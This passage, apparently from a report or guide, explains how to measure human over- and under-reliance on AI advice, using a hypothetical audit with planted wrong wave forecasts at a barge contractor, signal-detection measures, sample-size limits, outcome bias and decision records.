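under-reliance rate = wrong first answers kept despite right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

Researchers often report the opposites of these rates, called *relative self-reliance* (keeping a right answer against wrong advice) and *relative AI reliance* (switching from a wrong answer to right advice). In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine kept a right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to right advice only 30% of the time.

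An audit needs both rates because a change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were more likely to switch to right advice when explanations contained examples than when they gave feature weights. But people shown examples were less likely to keep a right answer than people given no explanation. A combined score can hide this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by two to four percentage points, but there was no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

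For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (forecast − first estimate).

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards a forecast, where zero means ignoring the forecast and one means adopting it. A ward manager who first expects a stay of eight days, sees a forecast of 12 and settles on 11 has a weight of 0.75. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this measure, unlike agreement or switching rates, extends to numerical estimates like these.

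A high weight on the forecast can be justified. If past errors have a standard deviation of four days for the manager and two days for the model, and the errors are independent and unbiased, the best weight is 4² / (4² + 2²), or 0.8, which is close to the manager's 0.75. The measure becomes erratic when the manager's first estimate is already near the forecast, so an auditor should leave those cases out.

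### An audit with planted errors

A forecast of 28% isn't wrong just because the sea stays calm, so the contractor can't use outcomes to sort past forecasts into right and wrong. It can avoid this problem by deliberately adding errors to forecasts.

In a hypothetical audit, the contractor's supervisors and planners review 100 past mornings. For each one, they study the buoy data and weather chart and answer "lift" or "wait". They then see the forecast and answer again. In 80 cases, the forecast is the genuine, corrected one, and the written rule determines the right answer. In the other 20, the contractor has swapped in a forecast from another date that leads to the opposite decision. The buoy data are enough to expose the swap.

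| | First answer right | Then changed to wrong | First answer wrong | Then changed to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong forecasts | 15 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 correct forecasts | 50 | 0 | 30 | 24 |

The over-reliance rate is 6/15, or 40%. The under-reliance rate is 6/30, or 20%, because six of the 30 wrong first answers stayed wrong despite a correct forecast.

Reviewers could partly tell correct forecasts from incorrect ones. When the forecast contradicted them, they switched to it 80% of the time if it was correct and 40% of the time if it was incorrect. If both rates had been 80%, the forecast's correctness would have made no difference to how often they switched.

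Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) from their general readiness to accept it (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of right advice people switch to, F is the share of wrong advice they switch to, and z(q) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share q of the area below it. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means a leaning towards acceptance. The contractor's reviewers have a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.3. Across ten datasets, people in the studies that Berger and colleagues analysed switched to right advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time. That works out at a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so those people were worse at telling the difference and more reluctant to switch.

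Published rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide cases of over-reliance by all first answers that differed from the advice, which would give 6/45, or 13%. An older definition includes every wrong final answer after wrong advice, even the five that were wrong from the start, and would give 11/20, or 55%. Fregosi and colleagues use odds, here 6 to 9. An audit report should therefore print the counts as well as the percentages.

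The reviewers' final answers were right in 83 cases, compared with 65 for their first answers and 80 for the forecasts. The improvement over the forecasts depends on how many errors the contractor chose to plant. If only 5% of live forecasts contained such a fault, reviewers with the same habits would lower accuracy from 95% to about 90%.

Review could still be worth having, because accepting a faulty forecast costs more on average than rejecting a correct one. Suppose every faulty forecast, if accepted, would lead to a lift when the true chance of high waves is 28%, and every correct forecast that reviewers reject would have allowed a lift at 1%. At the contractor's costs, catching a faulty forecast saves €1.2 million on average, and a needless wait wastes €150,000. In 1,000 decisions, reviewers would save about €27 million by catching 45% of the 50 faulty forecasts and waste about €11 million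 by rejecting 7.5% of the 950 correct ones.

### The gap to the best possible decision

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's decisions with the best decisions possible given the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice. It divides the shortfall into the loss from accepting advice too often or too rarely and the loss from accepting it in the wrong cases.

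The contractor's reviewers disagreed with the forecast in 45 cases, and the forecast was right in 30 of them. They also switched to the forecast 30 times, but six of those switches were to planted errors, and they rejected six correct forecasts. Telling them to trust the forecast less would probably prevent some mistakes and cause others. They need a better way to spot errors, such as routinely comparing the latest buoy reading with the forecast for the same hour.

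A reviewer who always chose correctly between their first answer and the forecast would get 95 cases right, since both were wrong in the other five. Following every forecast would get 80 right, so the reviewers could have gained 15 cases. They gained three and lost the other 12 by accepting the forecast when it was wrong and their first answer was right.

The target of 95 may be too high, because it assumes that reviewers can always tell from the evidence which answer is right. The contractor could ask an experienced marine forecaster to work through the same files without time pressure. If the forecaster scored 90, the reviewers' realistic shortfall would be 7 points instead of 12.

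Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school questions from *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* and found a similar pattern. People accepted the AI's answer too often, but this only slightly reduced their performance. Most of the reduction came from accepting it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even someone who reviewed its answers perfectly would have gained little by consulting the participants' first answers. An organisation with a system like that has little to gain from training people to review its answers.

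### Sample size and the effect of being tested

The 40% over-reliance rate comes from only 15 cases, and a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 64% could plausibly have produced it. For the 20% under-reliance rate, the range is about 10 to 37%. The ranges overlap, so the audit doesn't establish that over-reliance is more common than under-reliance.

Estimating the over-reliance rate to within ten percentage points either way would take about 92 cases in which the reviewer's first answer was right and the forecast was wrong. If reviewers' first answers are right three times in four, the test would need about 123 planted wrong forecasts. It would need more if a few people supplied most of the answers, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. With ten reviewers, the 15 cases come to one or two each, which is far too few to rank the reviewers.

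Airports have long planted errors in live work. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes X-ray machines that insert artificial images of threats during routine baggage screening. The machine shows screeners a message when they catch or miss a planted threat, and also when they raise an alarm and it has planted nothing.

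Screeners miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, and reviewers probably do the same with faulty forecasts. An audit in which one forecast in five is wrong may therefore make reviewers look more alert than they usually are. Writing down a first answer could also make them think harder than they would in live work. The contractor should tell staff that some cases are tests, but not which ones, and then compare their behaviour in the audit with the ordinary log. If reviewers open the buoy data in 95% of audit cases but only 40% of live ones, the audit probably underestimates over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues also treat heavy reliance with little checking as a warning sign, even when the usual measures look acceptable.

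### Planting errors safely

An airport can test its screeners by inserting a fake weapon into the image of a harmless bag, because nothing dangerous gets through if they miss it. On a working barge, someone could die if the supervisor failed to notice that a forecast was falsely calm. A falsely rough forecast is safer for the crew but could waste €200,000. The contractor should therefore run its tests on past mornings, or in a drill where the crane can't move. A hospital could use copies of records from patients who have already gone home.

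Some habits appear only under real time pressure. To test those, the contractor should have a second person, who knows about the planted forecast, hold the permit and reveal the test before anyone acts on the forecast. The contractor also has to keep planted forecasts out of the calibration record, or the next check of the model will include errors the model never made. Reviewers should see their results soon afterwards, without a penalty for mistakes, since people who fear the test may start rejecting sound forecasts to be safe.

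### Judging a single decision

Suppose the waves exceed 2.0 m after the supplier's original 18% forecast. This gives a manager little reason to conclude that the forecast was wrong, because it happens after a correct 18% forecast nearly one time in five. If the true chance was 28%, the exceedance was only about 1.6 times as likely as it would have been at 18%. A single unexpected outcome is stronger evidence against an extreme forecast. If the forecast had been 0.1%, an exceedance would be 280 times as likely under a true chance of 28% as under the forecast, so somebody should check the model that day.

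A good outcome is equally weak evidence that the decision was sound. A supervisor who lifts despite a forecast 18% chance of exceeding the limit will stay within it 82% of the time, and five such lifts in a row will all stay within it about 37% of the time. By then the supervisor may have a reputation for good judgement, even though each lift carried an expected loss of €900,000 to save €200,000 in waiting costs.

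Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two loan applications with identical details. The AI makes the same prediction for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judging by outcome would make reliance on the AI appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given the information available.

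That standard is fairer but easier to abuse, because after an accident anyone can claim to have had good reasons. It works only if people write their reasons down beforehand. Following the rule isn't a complete defence either. If the forecast gave a 3% chance of high waves but the buoy was already measuring 2.3 m, the supervisor should have stopped the lift.

Reviewers who know that a lift went wrong will find faults in the decision that they would otherwise have overlooked. The contractor can hide the outcome from them until they have written their verdict. It should also have them review a random sample of lifts that went well. If they review only failures, they will spend their time on unlucky decisions and miss reckless ones that succeeded.

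### The record of a decision

For the contractor's morning, the record might look like this:

| What to keep | Example | What it helps a later reviewer decide |
|---|---|---|
| The full forecast as shown | A copy of the screen ("28% chance of waves above 2.0 m, central forecast 1.6 m"), all 50 runs, the model version and the time of the run | Whether the forecast was current, and whether the screen matched the model's output |
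| The threshold | 4%, based on costs of €200,000 and €5 million | Whether the decision followed the rule in force that day |
| The reviewer's first estimate | 05:35, "Doubtful, swell building at the buoy" | Whether the forecast changed the reviewer's mind |
| The decision and the reason for it | 05:50, "Wait. 28% is above 4%, and the buoy gives no reason to doubt it" | Whether the reviewer considered the evidence |
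| The outcome, added later | Highest significant wave height that morning, 1.8 m | Whether the probabilities hold up over many mornings |

Here the sea stayed within the limit, so the wait cost €200,000 and prevented nothing. The first four rows still show a sound decision.

The software should timestamp each entry and keep the original if anyone edits it, because a first estimate written after the forecast appeared is of little use. The contractor also needs to record the wave height on mornings when it waited. Otherwise it cannot learn whether the forecasts that stopped a lift were too pessimistic.

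### What patterns over many cases point to

| Pattern | Likely source | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Waves exceed the limit more often than the stated probabilities imply, whoever is on duty | The model | Recalibrate it |
| Several reviewers write down the same wrong meaning, such as "rough for 28% of the morning" | The display | Reword the forecast and test it again |
| The probabilities hold up and people follow the rule, but accidents or lost days cost far more than planned | The rule | Recalculate the costs and the threshold |
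| One person gives way to wrong forecasts much more often than colleagues who saw the same cases | The reviewer | Training, or more time for checks |

The reliability table shows whether the model is at fault. If the forecasts are calibrated but supervisors keep overriding them for the same good reason, the rule is more likely to be at fault. For example, supervisors might repeatedly stop lifts when waves come from the side, which would suggest that the rule needs a separate limit for wave direction.

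It is harder to tell whether over-reliance comes from the display or the reviewer. If nearly all the reviewers accept planted errors, the display, the workload or pressure from managers is a more plausible cause than ten individual failings. To test the display, the contractor can show the same cases in a different format to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers. If their over-reliance rate falls, the display was at least part of the problem.

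Reviewers sometimes can't tell good forecasts from bad ones, even with a clear display and enough time. For these situations, Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. When they recombined past decisions from the ten datasets, this method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It required a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

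The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tie-breaker sided with that person only 47% of the time, while people who saw the AI's advice themselves kept their right answer 80% of the time. That trade-off could be worthwhile for sorting routine pump alerts. For the lift, where wrongly accepting one forecast of calm conditions can do far more harm than losing a day, the contractor would do better to wait whenever the supervisor and the forecast disagree.
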